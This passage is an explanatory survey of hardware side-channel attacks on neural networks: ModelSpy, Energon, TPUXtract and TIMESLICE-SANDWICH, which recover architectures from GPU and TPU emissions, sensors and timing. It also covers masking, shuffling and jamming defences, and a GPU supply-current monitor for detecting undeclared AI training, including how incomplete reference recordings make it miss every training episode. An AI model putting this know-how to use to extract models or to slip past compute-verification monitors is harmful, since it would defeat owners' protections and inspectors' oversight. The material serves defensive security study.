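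### How ModelSpy turns steps into layers

ModelSpy relies on the same physical effect but replaces the eye with a neural network. Xiao and colleagues describe the received signal as a product,

s(t) = c(t) · m(t)

where c(t) is the carrier wave that the GPU emits all the time and m(t) is the level of memory activity. They model this level as a sum of steps:

m(t) = A₁u(t − t₁) + A₂u(t − t₂) + …

The function u is 0 for negative numbers and 1 for positive ones, so each term switches on at its own moment and changes the level by its A. Suppose one layer starts after 10 milliseconds and raises the level from 0 to 3, and a second starts after 40 milliseconds and lowers it to 1. Then A₁ is 3 and A₂ is −2. The carrier gets stronger at 10 milliseconds and weaker at 40, so a receiver that tracks its strength records a staircase-shaped signal.

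There are too many possible architectures for an attacker to compare this staircase with a collection of known ones. Just five types of layer can form 5¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁷⁰, different sequences of 100 layers. ModelSpy therefore has to recognise individual layers in arrangements it has never encountered. After filtering out noise, it processes the recording in three stages. The first uses a transformer to describe each moment in the context of everything before and after it. The computation a transformer needs grows with the square of the recording's length, so ModelSpy first shortens the recording twentyfold and restores its resolution afterwards. The second stage labels each moment with a type of layer. In the third, eleven small networks each estimate one kind of layer setting. They make an estimate for every moment within a layer, and ModelSpy takes the most common value.

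Training such a system requires correctly labeled recordings, which are tedious to produce because the receiver and the GPU run on different clocks. To reduce the number of recordings needed, Xiao and colleagues used developer software on their own GPUs to log memory accesses and the layer running at each moment. These logs rise and fall with the radio signal, although they are smoother. The group trained ModelSpy first on the logs, with artificial noise added, and then on a much smaller set of radio recordings. An attacker needs the logs only for training and doesn't have to collect any from the victim's machine.

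The experiments covered 2,820 architectures with 2 to 152 layers, including variants of well-known image classifiers and of BERT, a language model from 2018. The group ran each architecture ten times on each of five graphics cards, for a total of 141,000 trials, most of them memory logs.

| Purpose | Signal | Architectures | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training | Memory log | 2,300 | 115,000 |
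| Second training | Radio | 260 | 13,000 |
| Testing | Radio | 260 | 13,000 |

Without the logs, accuracy in identifying layers fell from 97.6% to 92.5%, and accuracy in estimating their settings fell from 94.2% to 86.2%.

### What the accuracy figures measure

ModelSpy's 97.6% score for layer segmentation is the share of moments in the recording that it assigned to the right type of layer, so long layers count for more than short ones. If a network spends 98% of its time on convolutions, a system could score 98% and still miss every other layer. ModelSpy scored more than 92.3% on most types of layer, but did worse on several that finish quickly, such as additions.

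A stricter measure is the edit distance, which is the number of layers that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the reconstructed sequence into the true one, divided by the true number of layers. ModelSpy averaged 0.14, or 14 corrections for every 100 layers. The figure was 0.046 for variants of the simple classifier AlexNet, 0.093 for BERT and 0.20 for the much deeper ResNet-101. Maia and colleagues averaged 0.118 with a sensor almost touching the cable. The two groups tested different networks and chips, so the comparison is rough, but ModelSpy seems to have lost little accuracy by measuring from a metre away. When Xiao and colleagues applied the older method to their own radio recordings, its edit distance was 0.49.

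ModelSpy identified layer settings correctly 94.0% of the time overall, but only 78.3% of the time for LSTM layers, an older design for processing sequences that breaks down into many brief operations. At 94% accuracy, if errors were independent, an attacker would get every setting right in a network with 50 settings in only about 5% of attempts.

The group also trained the four reconstructed image classifiers from scratch on the same data as the originals, and each came within one percentage point of the original's accuracy. The reconstructions are therefore usable, but similar accuracy is weak evidence that they are exact, because different architectures can perform the same task equally well. In Maia and colleagues' experiments, the reconstructed AlexNet scored about 85% and the original less than 82%.

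### Distance, walls and unfamiliar hardware

The main results come from measurements taken a metre away, with training and test recordings from the same type of card. When Xiao and colleagues varied the conditions, they used a single card, the RTX 3060 Ti, and 100 architectures.

| Condition | Layers | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacle | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Behind a concrete wall | 96.1% | 85.7% |
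| Wi-Fi router one metre from the GPU | 88.4% | 80.7% |
| Five metres away | above 86.7% | 81.7% |
| Trained on PyTorch, tested on TensorFlow | 66.9% | 65.3% |

Wood and glass affected the identification of layers about as little as concrete did. Distance mattered more, and accuracy fell quickly beyond five metres. At seven metres, the attack labelled only 42.3% of moments correctly. Xiao and colleagues put the working range at six metres, and mention a preliminary test in which a larger antenna worked from more than ten metres away.

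Accuracy falls in the last row of the table because the software libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow can carry out the same layer in different ways. A program can compute a convolution as a matrix multiplication or through a Fourier transform, and the two methods produce different memory access patterns. One library may also mix them. In a 12-layer network that the group recorded, layers 5 to 8 used the Fourier method and the others used matrix multiplication. Training on both libraries solved the problem, with 97.5% accuracy on PyTorch and 95.0% on TensorFlow.

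Unfamiliar hardware causes a similar drop. The five cards belong to two generations, Nvidia's 30 and 40 series. When the group trained ModelSpy on one card and tested it on another from the same series, it averaged 91.6% for the 30 series and 85.5% for the 40 series. Across generations, the average was 70.5%, and the worst pair reached 60.3%. An attacker doesn't need to own the exact model of card, but has to find out roughly what the target is running and prepare for it. ModelSpy also has difficulty with layers whose settings never appeared in its training data, such as kernels with an even width.

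### From an architecture to adversarial examples

Xiao and colleagues used the stolen architectures for an attack that creates adversarial examples on a substitute model (a surrogate) and then shows them to the victim. They changed each image x in the direction that increases the surrogate's error L the fastest:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

With ε = 0.03, no pixel value changes by more than 0.03. The success rate is the share of images that also fool the victim. The baseline was an ensemble of surrogates, a common choice for an attacker who does not know the architecture. ModelSpy's reconstructions raised the success rate by an average of 22.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and by 19.8 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Their success rates came within four points of those achieved by surrogates with the exact architecture.

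The individual CIFAR-10 results show where the gain comes from. The third column gives the best result from a surrogate with one of the other four architectures.

| Victim | Ensemble | Best other architecture | ModelSpy | Exact architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 17% | 17% | 44% | 47% |
| VGG | 31% | 40% | 49% | 49% |
| ResNet-34 | 42% | 60% | 64% | 68% |
| ResNet-101 | 41% | 56% | 56% | 58% |
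| Vision transformer | 24% | 20% | 59% | 59% |

Against ResNet-101, a surrogate with the smaller ResNet-34 architecture worked as well as ModelSpy's reconstruction. An attacker who knew only that the victim was a ResNet would have done almost as well. Against the vision transformer, which classifies images, every surrogate of a different type failed at least 80% of the time. Knowing the model's family therefore helps this attack a lot, while knowing the exact settings may add little.

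### "AI servers" and desktop graphics cards

Press accounts described ModelSpy as a threat to larger systems than the group had tested. The Popular Science headline says that hackers can break into AI servers with an antenna, although the article explains that the attack does not reach a model's weights or training data. KAIST's press release, *AI Blueprints Stolen with a Single Antenna... Countermeasures Also Proposed*, refers to "five types of the latest GPUs". According to Nanowerk's *Single antenna can steal AI model blueprints through walls* (2026), the attack worked on all five at up to six metres and through walls.

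The five cards were the RTX 3060, 3060 Ti, 3070, 4060 and 4060 Ti. All are consumer desktop cards released between 2020 and 2023, with 8 to 16 gigabytes of memory. Only the 3060 Ti went through the distance and wall tests. The 97.6% reported in the press is the average for all five cards at the standard distance of one metre.

A language model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, so operators have to divide it among several GPUs. Each GPU then runs only some of the layers, and the GPUs' emissions overlap at the antenna. Xiao and colleagues suggest using several antennas to separate them but leave this to future work, and the conference slides for *Peering Inside the Black-Box* list it as a challenge. Maia and colleagues could tell the GPUs in one workstation apart, but only because their sensor was right next to one of the power cables.

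The evidence on language models is also limited. ModelSpy reconstructed variants of BERT, which is small by today's standards. For newer models, the paper shows only traces with visible repeating layers. One trace is labelled "ChatGPT", but it presumably comes from a smaller relative, because OpenAI does not release the models behind ChatGPT for others to run. Kraken's far-field test used a newer language model, but it targeted individual weights rather than the architecture. ModelSpy's results apply most directly to a workstation under a desk, or to a computer in a vehicle or at the roadside.

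### Jamming and dummy workloads

One of the two defences Xiao and colleagues propose is jamming, which covers the GPU's emissions with artificial radio noise. The Wi-Fi router in their experiment acted as an accidental jammer, but it reduced the attacker's accuracy by less than nine percentage points at a distance of one metre and had almost no effect at two. A stronger jammer would have to cover a wide band that includes Wi-Fi frequencies, so it could also disrupt the office network.

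The second defence is to run dummy workloads on the GPU alongside the real model. To measure how much dummy work is needed, Maia and colleagues trained their classifier on clean signals and then gradually increased the background load. Light loads reduced the classifier's accuracy only slightly, but it fell below 50% when the background work occupied 45–50% of the GPU. The real model used between 10% and 45%, so the dummy work had to be at least as heavy as the work it was hiding. An operator who protected every GPU this way would lose about half of their total GPU capacity.

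Dummy layers inside the model use fewer resources. The program copies the data at some point in the network, runs an extra convolution or pooling step on the copy and discards the result, so the model's answers stay the same. In the experiments by Maia and colleagues, the classifier still identified every extra step correctly but could not detect that the results were discarded, so the reconstructed architecture was wrong. The delay grows in proportion to the number and size of the added steps. Liang and colleagues suggest a variant with repeated ReLU layers, since applying ReLU ten times has the same effect as applying it once.

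None of the three groups tested these defences against an attacker who had prepared for them. A model that serves many users repeatedly runs the same layers, so an attacker could record thousands of runs and average out random noise. Averaging would not remove dummy layers that stay in the same place, but an attacker might learn to recognise their common patterns. Shielded racks weaken the emissions without slowing the GPU, but neither shielding nor jamming would help against an attacker who reads the chip's own sensors.

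### Energon

Nvidia's standard monitoring tools let users without administrator rights read a GPU's power and temperature sensors. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) used these readings to identify transformers. The attacker is a cloud customer who shares a physical GPU with the victim. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) can divide a card into partitions with separate computing units and memory, but the sensors measure the whole card. The power readings an attacker takes from one partition therefore also reflect the victim's work in another.

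Chaudhuri and colleagues ran their main experiments on an Nvidia A40, a data-centre card that does not support MIG, so they did not demonstrate this last step. Later research supports their assumption. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026), a program without administrator rights could read the power draw of an entire A100, even though its container had access to only one small partition of the card. The researchers controlled this machine, and a commercial cloud provider may block such queries.

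The readings arrive only a few times per second, too slowly to show individual layers of a fast model. But they show some structure when a transformer translates a sentence on a small laptop GPU. The first half of the network, the encoder, processes the whole sentence at once and raises the power draw a little. The second half, the decoder, produces the translation word by word, and the power draw climbs in steps as its input grows with each word. On the A40, the group instead ran each model continuously for two minutes. Larger models drew more power and heated the card faster, and a neural network learned to recognise the resulting curves.

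The classifier named the right family 89% of the time on average for eight language models from four families (T5, MarianMT, Meta and Google), and 84.75% of the time for eight vision transformers, also from four families. A second classifier then identified the exact model within a family without errors. This was easier than it sounds, because the Meta family had two models, one with twice as many layers as the other. Accuracy stayed high when other programs ran on the GPU at the same time. With matrix multiplication in the background, the classifier still named the language family correctly 89.25% of the time.

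Energon labels every model as one of eight known models, even if the victim is running a different one, whereas ModelSpy can reconstruct networks that were not in its training data. Chaudhuri and colleagues let the card cool to 28 °C before each Energon recording. They argue that a real attacker would not need to do this when the same model runs continuously. But a rented card may already be hot, and the heating curve would then look different or disappear.

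The group also used the leaked information to build surrogates for two of Google's vision transformers. Adversarial examples made with these surrogates succeeded about 93% of the time. How much the leak contributed is unclear, because the group did not compare them with surrogates of other architectures. The results in the ModelSpy paper suggest that knowing the victim was a transformer would account for much of the success.

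Access to power and temperature readings is easier to block than radio emissions. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend that only administrators see these readings, while customers see how busy the GPU is and how much memory is in use. Nvidia replied that operators should switch off the readings for sensitive uses, including MIG and confidential computing, and that it was considering how much of this data it could safely expose. The researchers also suggest preparing several smaller versions of a model and choosing one at random for each query, so that no single pattern identifies the model.

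### An inspector uses the same signal

Governments that agree to limit AI training would need to check what a company's GPUs are doing. Software readings are of little use because the company controls the software and, as Gargiulo and Kulp point out, could falsify them. An inspector can instead measure the current on the wires that supply the GPU. Gargiulo and Kulp trained a classifier on examples of both permitted and prohibited work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tried a method that needs examples only of permitted work. The company declares what the GPU will run, the inspector records the current during that work, and any current that looks different sets off an alarm.

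Kimpson recorded the current of one Nvidia H200 for 23.4 hours and cut the recordings into windows of five seconds. The declared work consisted of a language model reading prompts, the same model generating text, and the GPU standing idle. An algorithm called an isolation forest learned what these windows look like. It splits the data again and again at random values of random features until each window is alone. An unusual window needs fewer splits, which gives it a higher score:

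score = 2^(−h/c)

where h is the average number of splits needed to isolate the window and c is the typical number for a data set of that size. A typical window scores about 0.5. Kimpson set the threshold at the level that 5% of a separate set of permitted recordings exceeded, which was 0.629. A window therefore counts as suspicious if it takes less than about two-thirds of the typical number of splits. To avoid false alarms from single windows, the monitor goes off only when three out of five consecutive windows are suspicious.

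The method flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, even when Kimpson had disguised the training. On a separate test day, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of undeclared training, with a median delay of 3 seconds. The episodes lasted between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. The alarm was already on when 47 of them began, so those detections are weaker evidence than the rest.

There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, nearly all of it idle time. The model generated text for only 0.475 hours, and no false alarm occurred in that time, but that is too short to establish the long-term rate. If false alarms occur at random at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λ = 3/T. A rate of up to 6.3 false alarms an hour during text generation is therefore still compatible with the result. Even the lower rate from the idle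 periods, one in 8.35 hours, would add up to about 1,200 false alarms an hour across 10,000 GPUs.

An alarm also shows only that the work differs from what was declared. The alarm was on 99.8% of the time when the GPU ran undeclared programs unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation and may have a harmless explanation. A classifier built to recognize AI training gives a more specific result, but it can mislabel kinds of permitted work that were not in its training data. One of two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp published labeled every window of prompt processing in Kimpson's recordings as training.

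The reference recordings have to be complete. When Kimpson left out prompt reading, the monitor flagged all of it, so an inspector would notice the mistake. When the algorithm learned only from text generation but the data used to set the threshold still included idle periods, the threshold rose to 0.786 and the monitor missed all 188 episodes. This mistake is harder to spot because the monitor raised no alarms, but an inspector can uncover it by running a known training job and checking whether the monitor reacts. Kimpson also advises inspectors to supervise the reference recordings and spread them over several days, since a monitor using a short reference from one day flagged 29% of ordinary text generation on other days.

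Permitted windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and training, which was prohibited, scored between 0.66 and 0.71, so the ranges overlapped slightly. The only AI model in the study had 168 million weights and ran on a single GPU. A company that serves many large models would have to declare and record far more kinds of work, and Kimpson did not test whether those kinds of work would still look different from training.

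## Recovering layer settings from Google's Edge TPU, and protecting it

ModelSpy had difficulty with layer settings that never appeared in its training data. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem on Google's Edge TPU, a small chip built only to run neural networks. The attack needs no training data because the attacker tries candidate layers on the chip itself and keeps the one whose recording best matches the victim's. It recovers the layers' types and settings, but not the weights.

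The Edge TPU performs up to 4 trillion operations per second on about two watts. Google has not published the chip's internal design or instruction set. Google's larger data-centre TPUs are better documented, and they are built around a grid of multiplying units called a systolic array.

### How a systolic array works

Each unit in the grid holds one weight. In every clock cycle it multiplies this weight by an incoming number, adds the product to a partial sum from the unit above and passes the new sum down. Suppose a column holds the weights 2, 1 and 3, and the inputs are 4, 5 and 6. The first unit passes on 2 × 4 = 8, the second adds 1 × 5 to make 13, and the third adds 3 × 6 to make 31, the finished sum. Meanwhile the inputs move sideways, so the next column does the same work with its own weights one cycle later, and the calculation crosses the grid diagonally.

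This arrangement saves energy because the chip reads each input from memory once and uses it in many columns. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes an array of 256 × 256 units. Google's recent v6e and TPU7x chips still use arrays of that size, according to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*. Nvidia's Tensor Cores, the target of Kraken, use a variant of the same method, as *A Computational Model for Tensor Core Units* (2019) explains.

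The running time of such an array is easy to predict. An array of N × N units processes a batch of B inputs in

2N + B

clock cycles, according to *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array* (2018). With N = 256, a batch of 100 takes 612 cycles and a batch of 1,000 takes 1,512. The values of the weights and inputs make no difference. If a layer is too large for the array, the chip cuts it into blocks, and the number of blocks again depends only on the layer's size.

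Jouppi and colleagues also left out caches and other features that make the timing of ordinary processors vary from run to run. They did this to make response times reliable, but it also helps an observer, because two runs of the same layer look similar. The chip often computes one layer at a time, and the array sometimes has to wait for one layer's results before starting the next, so a pause can mark the boundary between layers. The Edge TPU may differ in detail, but Kurian and colleagues found that its layers also leave regular, repeatable patterns.

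### One layer at a time

Kurian and colleagues first listed the settings a layer could have. A convolutional layer, for example, has nine options for the number of kernels, six for kernel size, and two each for stride, padding and activation function, which makes 432 combinations.

| Type of layer | Possible settings |
|---|---|
| Convolutional | 432 |
| Depthwise convolutional (one kernel per channel) | 48 |
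| Pooling (shrinks the image) | 48 |
| Fully connected | 5,000 |
| Total | 5,528 |

A classifier trained in advance could learn to recognise 5,528 kinds of first layer. The second layer is harder to recognise because its signal also depends on the first. In one test, two networks had identical pooling layers, but the convolution before them had 8 kernels in one network and 32 in the other. The pooling layer in the 32-kernel network had four times as much data to process, so its recording looked quite different. A classifier would therefore need a category for every pair of layers, about 30 million, to identify the second layer, and one for every sequence of three to identify the third.

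TPUXtract works without these categories. The attacker builds a model with one layer, runs it with each possible combination of settings and records the chip's emissions. One recording per combination is enough. A program slides each recording along the victim's trace and calculates the correlation at every position, using the same coefficient as correlation power analysis. The highest correlation identifies both the layer's settings and the moment it begins. The attacker then fixes this layer, adds a second one, tests every combination again, and continues layer by layer to the end of the victim's trace.

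This works because layers run in order, so a later layer cannot change the recording of an earlier one. In a network with ten layers and 100 options for each, the attacker needs at most 10 × 100 = 1,000 trials. Testing complete networks would take up to 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, trials. MobileNet V1 has 28 layers with 5,528 options each, which makes about 155,000 trials layer by layer, compared with about 10¹⁰⁵ for complete networks.

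Recovering each layer takes about three hours, nearly all of it spent recording candidates. MobileNet V1 would take three and a half days, and the largest model in the study, an object detector with 242 layers, would take about a month. The attacker could save time by testing likely settings first. For example, a network rarely has two pooling layers in a row, so after finding one, the attacker could try other layer types first.

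### What 99.91% accuracy leaves out

The group tested 18 published models for tasks such as classifying images, detecting objects and estimating body posture. It recovered every setting in 14 of them, and the average accuracy was 99.91%. The mistakes in the other four were small. In MobileNet V2, for example, the attack got one of 308 settings wrong, finding 963 neurons in a fully connected layer that had 965.

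These results are better than ModelSpy's, but the attacker has more access because they measure right at the chip and can run their own models on it. The owner of a development board can do this easily, whereas a finished product may accept only its manufacturer's models. The attack also works only if the true settings are among the candidates. The published list includes only powers of two for the number of kernels, but MobileNet V2 has layers with 24, 96 and 160 kernels, so the search for that model must have covered options missing from the list.

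The accuracy figure also does not cover how the layers are connected. In 17 of the 18 models, some layers receive data from two or more earlier layers and add or join it. The recording shows that an addition took place, and one input comes from the layer just before it, but the other could come from any earlier layer. Kurian and colleagues propose setting the weights of earlier layers to zero, one layer at a time, and checking whether the signal of the addition weakens. This would require the attacker to interfere with the victim's model, which the group did not demonstrate. The method also fails where the network joins data without adding it.

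For the accuracy tests, the group assumed that the attacker guesses these connections correctly. That is reasonable for a familiar design such as ResNet, whose connections follow a published pattern, but less so for a new one. A wrong guess does not prevent the attacker from recovering the settings of later layers.

### Other dedicated chips

In *AI Attacks AI*, Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay attacked NVDLA, an open-source accelerator design that Nvidia also uses in its Jetson Xavier boards. They built NVDLA into a test system and used its power draw and timing to identify the number and types of layers, kernel sizes and numbers of output neurons. Accuracy was above 95% on LeNet, a small digit classifier, even though NVDLA performs several steps at once and an operating system was running in the background. Like ModelSpy, the attack relies on classifiers trained in advance.

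Gupta and colleagues also review three attacks on Intel's Neural Compute Stick, an accelerator that plugs into a USB port. One identified well-known models from their running time. Another recovered a model from the host computer's memory chips after freezing them. The third recovered only some of a model's weights from the stick's emissions.

Weights are harder to recover from these chips because so many units work at once. Brosch and colleagues, whose own power analysis failed at eight parallel units, describe two earlier attempts on FPGAs. One recovered weights from a systolic array with only nine units. The other targeted a much more parallel accelerator but succeeded only with kernels that had a single input and output channel. An attacker who can measure a few units separately may do better, so parallelism alone is not a reliable defence.

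### Masking and shuffling

Masking is a stronger defence borrowed from cryptography. The chip splits a value x into two shares, a random number r and the remainder (x − r) mod k, where "mod k" means that counting restarts at 0 after k − 1. It computes on the shares separately and combines the results at the end.

Take an input of 20, a secret weight of 3 and k = 256. The chip has to calculate 3 × 20 = 60.

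| Run | Random share | Other share | 3 × random share | 3 × other share | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 76 | 88 | 228 | 60 |
| 2 | 50 | 226 | 150 | 166 | 60 |
| 3 | 7 | 13 | 21 | 39 | 60 |

All results are mod 256, so in the first run 3 × 200 = 600 becomes 88, and 88 + 228 = 316 becomes 60. An attacker who knows the input and correctly guesses the weight predicts the signal that processing 60 would produce, but the chip processes 88 and 228 in one run and 150 and 166 in the next. Each share on its own is equally likely to take any value, so the prediction does not correlate with either share.

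*MaskedNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2019) was the first work to apply masking to a neural network accelerator. Its FPGA design classified handwritten digits using weights of +1 and −1. An attack succeeded after 200 traces when masking was off, but failed even after 100,000 when it was on.

Neural networks are harder to mask than ciphers, partly because their arithmetic has negative numbers, while cipher arithmetic usually wraps around, as in the table. If x and r both lie between 0 and 255 and the chip calculates x − r without wrapping, the result is positive about 75% of the time when x is above 128 and only about 25% of the time when it is below. The sign therefore reveals something about x. Dubey and colleagues calculated the sign in special circuits that draw nearly constant power, but 40,000 traces were enough to detect a remaining leak.

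Activation functions are also difficult to mask, because whether a sum is positive depends on both shares together, while multiplication and addition can be done on each share separately. The group's design works out the sign one bit at a time, using a fresh random number at each step, and never adds the shares. Largely because of such circuits, the masked design needed 2.7 times as many logic elements as the unmasked one. It also took 2.3 times as long because it processes the shares one after the other.

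Two shares do not stop an attacker who combines information from both. Such a second-order attack succeeded after about 3,700 traces. More shares would make the attack harder but also add overhead.

Designers can trade time for chip area. *BoMaNet* (2020) presents the first fully masked accelerator, including the sign. *PermuteV* (2025) reports that this design is only 3.5% slower than an unprotected one but takes up 5.9 times the area. *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that another masked design needs 64% more area but 5.5 times the energy.

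Shuffling adds less overhead. The chip leaves the values unchanged but performs the multiplications in a random order. With 16 multiplications, the one the attacker wants happens at any given moment in only one trace out of 16. The correlation drops to a sixteenth, so an attacker who doesn't try to undo the shuffling needs 16² = 256 times as many traces. On a small processor, the hardware shuffling in *BlackJack* (2023) adds 0.56% to the running time and 2.46% to the area. *ShuffleV* (2025) reports between 0.39% and 25.83% more running time for neural networks, depending partly on the size of the shuffling buffer.

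Shuffling only raises the number of traces an attacker needs, but it can reinforce masking. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) adds shuffling to a masked accelerator to make second-order attacks more difficult. Not all randomness protects a chip well. In *Double Strike*, Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues (2026) broke a defence that randomly skips less important multiplications, and recovered 96% of the important weights they targeted on a microcontroller.

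### A defence inside the model

Owners of an Edge TPU can only give it a model that Google's compiler accepts. They cannot add masking circuits to the chip or change the order in which it multiplies. One defence is therefore built into the model, which chooses randomly between different sets of weights. This makes the defence closer to shuffling than to masking.

Its designers train two or more versions of each layer, with different weights that do the same job. For each batch of training examples, the program picks a random version of every layer and adjusts only those versions. Each version thus learns to work with all versions of the other layers. With two versions of each of six layers, there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and all of them have to give good answers. An additional penalty in training keeps the versions from becoming too similar.

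When the model is in use, it has to choose a version at random for each run, but the Edge TPU's compiler rejects "if" instructions. An early form of the defence builds one out of ReLU, which the chip does support:

z = ReLU(r) · x + ReLU(−r) · y

If the random number r is 1, the second term is zero and z equals x. If r is −1, z equals y. A later form runs all versions of a layer in random order and keeps only one result.

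The designers describe the slowdown as moderate. A layer with two versions needs about twice as much arithmetic, so protecting only the most exposed layers saves time. The early form reduced one digit classifier's accuracy from 97.35% to 95.89%. The later form changes accuracy by less than 1%.

The chip receives the random choices as extra inputs, so the software that supplies them has to keep them secret. An attacker who can set these inputs can turn off the defence.

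### How well it works

The designers tested the defence with leakage assessment, which here compares traces for one fixed image with traces for random images. This produces a t-score, and a score above 4.5 counts as a detectable leak. In the early tests, switching on the random choices roughly halved the score. The table shows later results for an image classifier with two versions of each layer, based on 20,000 traces. The score grows with the square root of the number of traces, so the last column shows how many times as many traces an observer would need to get the original score back.

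| Layer | Unprotected | Protected | Increase in traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 207 | 186 | 1.2 times |
| Convolution 2 | 542 | 280 | 3.7 times |
| Convolution 3 | 461 | 184 | 6.3 times |
| Convolution 4 | 318 | 178 | 3.2 times |
| Fully connected layers | 272 | 20 | 185 times |

Every layer still leaks far more than the threshold allows. The first layer improves least because it processes the image directly and the defence randomises only the weights. A user's image may therefore remain exposed even when the weights are better protected.

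With more dissimilar versions, the designers brought the score below 4.5 for most of a network. They estimate the highest score to expect as

t = t₁ / √(1 + c · d² · (V − 1)/V)

where t₁ is the score without protection, V is the number of versions, d is the smallest distance between their weights and c is a constant found by measurement. Suppose c · d² is 30. Two versions then reduce the score by a factor of 4, and eight versions by a factor of 5.2. Beyond two versions, making them more different helps more than adding new ones. In small layers, extra versions can even crowd together and reduce d.

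The formula is useful for comparing designs but not for certifying them. In one layer of a digit classifier, the formula's predictions differed from measurements by about 7 points on average, more than the threshold. A low score also does not show how many traces an attacker would need to recover a weight.

The defence does little to hide the architecture. To compare traces, its designers first had to find where each layer began, which they did with TPUXtract's methods, including recordings of single candidate layers. Each protected layer shows up as several similar blocks in a row. An attacker might at first count these as separate layers, but the repetition would strongly suggest that the model uses this defence.

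To hide the architecture, Kurian and colleagues suggest running dummy operations at random points between layers, changing the order of layers from run to run where the network allows it, or merging several layers into one. Random changes would disrupt the comparison with candidate recordings, but like the weight defence, they need a source of randomness and extra computing time. Merging layers needs no randomness but requires changes to the software libraries that run the model.

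## What another program on the same machine can learn

Unlike the attacks on the Edge TPU, which need a sensor right next to the chip, an attack from another program on the same machine needs only a clock, because programs that share a machine affect each other's timing. Cloud operators have customers share machines to avoid paying for idle hardware, and the kind of information that leaks depends on how the machine is shared.

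### How programs share a machine

Nvidia GPUs use time slicing by default. Each program gets the whole chip for a moment, then the GPU pauses it and runs the next one in rotation. If a program needs only a tenth of the computing units, the rest stay idle during its turn.

Spatial sharing reduces this waste by running several programs side by side. With Nvidia's Multi-Process Service (MPS), the GPU treats the work of several programs as if it came from one, and the programs share caches and memory. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), available only on server cards, separates programs more strictly by dividing the card into partitions, each with its own part of the cache.

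Programs also share the server's CPU. Each core has its own small caches, and all cores share a larger one. In *Spill The Beans*, Adiletta and Sunar (2025) measured about 100 clock cycles to read data from a cache and about 370 to read it from main memory. Cache attacks such as Cache Telepathy rely on this difference.

### Measuring a neighbour's turn

Kim, Lim and colleagues showed in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (USENIX Security 2026) that time slicing leaks information even when programs do not compete for a cache or memory. They first measured how long a slice lasts, because Nvidia has not fully disclosed this. They ran a loop that did no work alongside another program and gradually lengthened the loop. Loops of up to 2 milliseconds took about as long as they did alone. From 2.1 milliseconds on, they took noticeably longer, because the GPU interrupted them to run the other program. A slice therefore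 lasts at most about 2 milliseconds, and it ends sooner if a program has less work to do.

For the attack, the group used a loop that needs 2.5 milliseconds, slightly more than one slice. Suppose the neighbour has 0.5 milliseconds of work:

| Time | What the GPU runs |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2.1 ms | First part of the attacker's loop |
| 2.1 to 2.6 ms | The neighbour's work |
| 2.6 to 3.0 ms | Last 0.4 ms of the attacker's loop |

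Measuring adds about 0.2 milliseconds, so the attacker records 3.2 milliseconds from start to finish. In general, the recorded time is

T = 2.5 + d + 0.2

where d is the length of the neighbour's slice. If the next loop takes 4.2 milliseconds, the neighbour ran for 1.5. By repeating the loop thousands of times, the attacker gets a long list of slice lengths.

A longer loop, such as one of 4.5 milliseconds, would be less useful because it would span two of the neighbour's slices and reveal only their total length. The method is also less precise when the neighbour's job does not fit into one slice. For example, the GPU splits a 3-millisecond job into pieces of about 2.1 and 0.9 milliseconds, and the attacker may observe either one.

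Many earlier GPU attacks relied on contention, in which two programs slow each other down by competing for the same cache or memory. Attackers often had to get their program onto a particular part of the chip, or read performance counters, which record events such as memory accesses. Nvidia restricted these counters to administrators after researchers used them to spy on other programs. Leaky DNN, an attack that Mohammadi and colleagues describe as recovering layer dimensions from a shared GPU, got around the restriction by using an outdated driver. TIMESLICE-SANDWICH only requires the attacker to run an ordinary program on the victim's GPU, without contention, special placement or privileged counters.

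### Twenty models and two hundred websites

In the first demonstration, a neighbour trained one of 20 image classifiers. Each architecture produces a repeating pattern of slices. VGG-13, for example, has two more layers than VGG-11, and its pattern extends over more measurements. The group recorded all 20 models in advance and trained a neural network to tell them apart. Its average F1 score on three consumer graphics cards was 94.4%, while random guessing would score about 5%. The F1 score combines the share of identifications that are correct with the share of each model's runs that the network identifies. The result was almost the same when the neighbour trained on photographs that the attacker had not used in preparation, so the pattern depends mainly on the architecture.

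In the second demonstration, the victim opened one of 200 websites in the Chrome browser, and the attack identified the right one 92.8% of the time. The blinking cursor on Google's home page produces a regular pattern, while the videos on TikTok keep the GPU steadily busy. Switching on MPS did not help the victim. MPS covers only programs written for CUDA, Nvidia's computing platform, so the GPU still alternated between the attacker's program and the browser's graphics.

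In both tests, the attack chose from a fixed list of possible answers. Like Energon, it can recognise only what the attacker has recorded beforehand. Other programs running on the GPU also interfere with it. With one to three of them running, the F1 score averaged 85.9% if the attacker had prepared with the same number, but 67.7% if the number had changed, and 50.2% in the worst case. The lower figures are probably more realistic for a busy cloud GPU, where customers come and go. Kim and colleagues suggest that an attacker could check the current load with Nvidia's monitoring tool and adapt to it.

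Nvidia acknowledged the findings but said such attacks are hard to eliminate entirely without a large loss of performance. For customers with sensitive work, it recommended MIG and confidential computing, which protects data even from the machine's operator. MIG should stop this attack because each partition has its own schedule, but it is not a complete defence. *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) presents a side-channel attack on the way MIG divides the cache.

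### Why each token touches a different place in memory

Slice lengths can identify a model but are too coarse to reveal what a user typed. CPU caches can reveal the text because of how a language model looks up embeddings.

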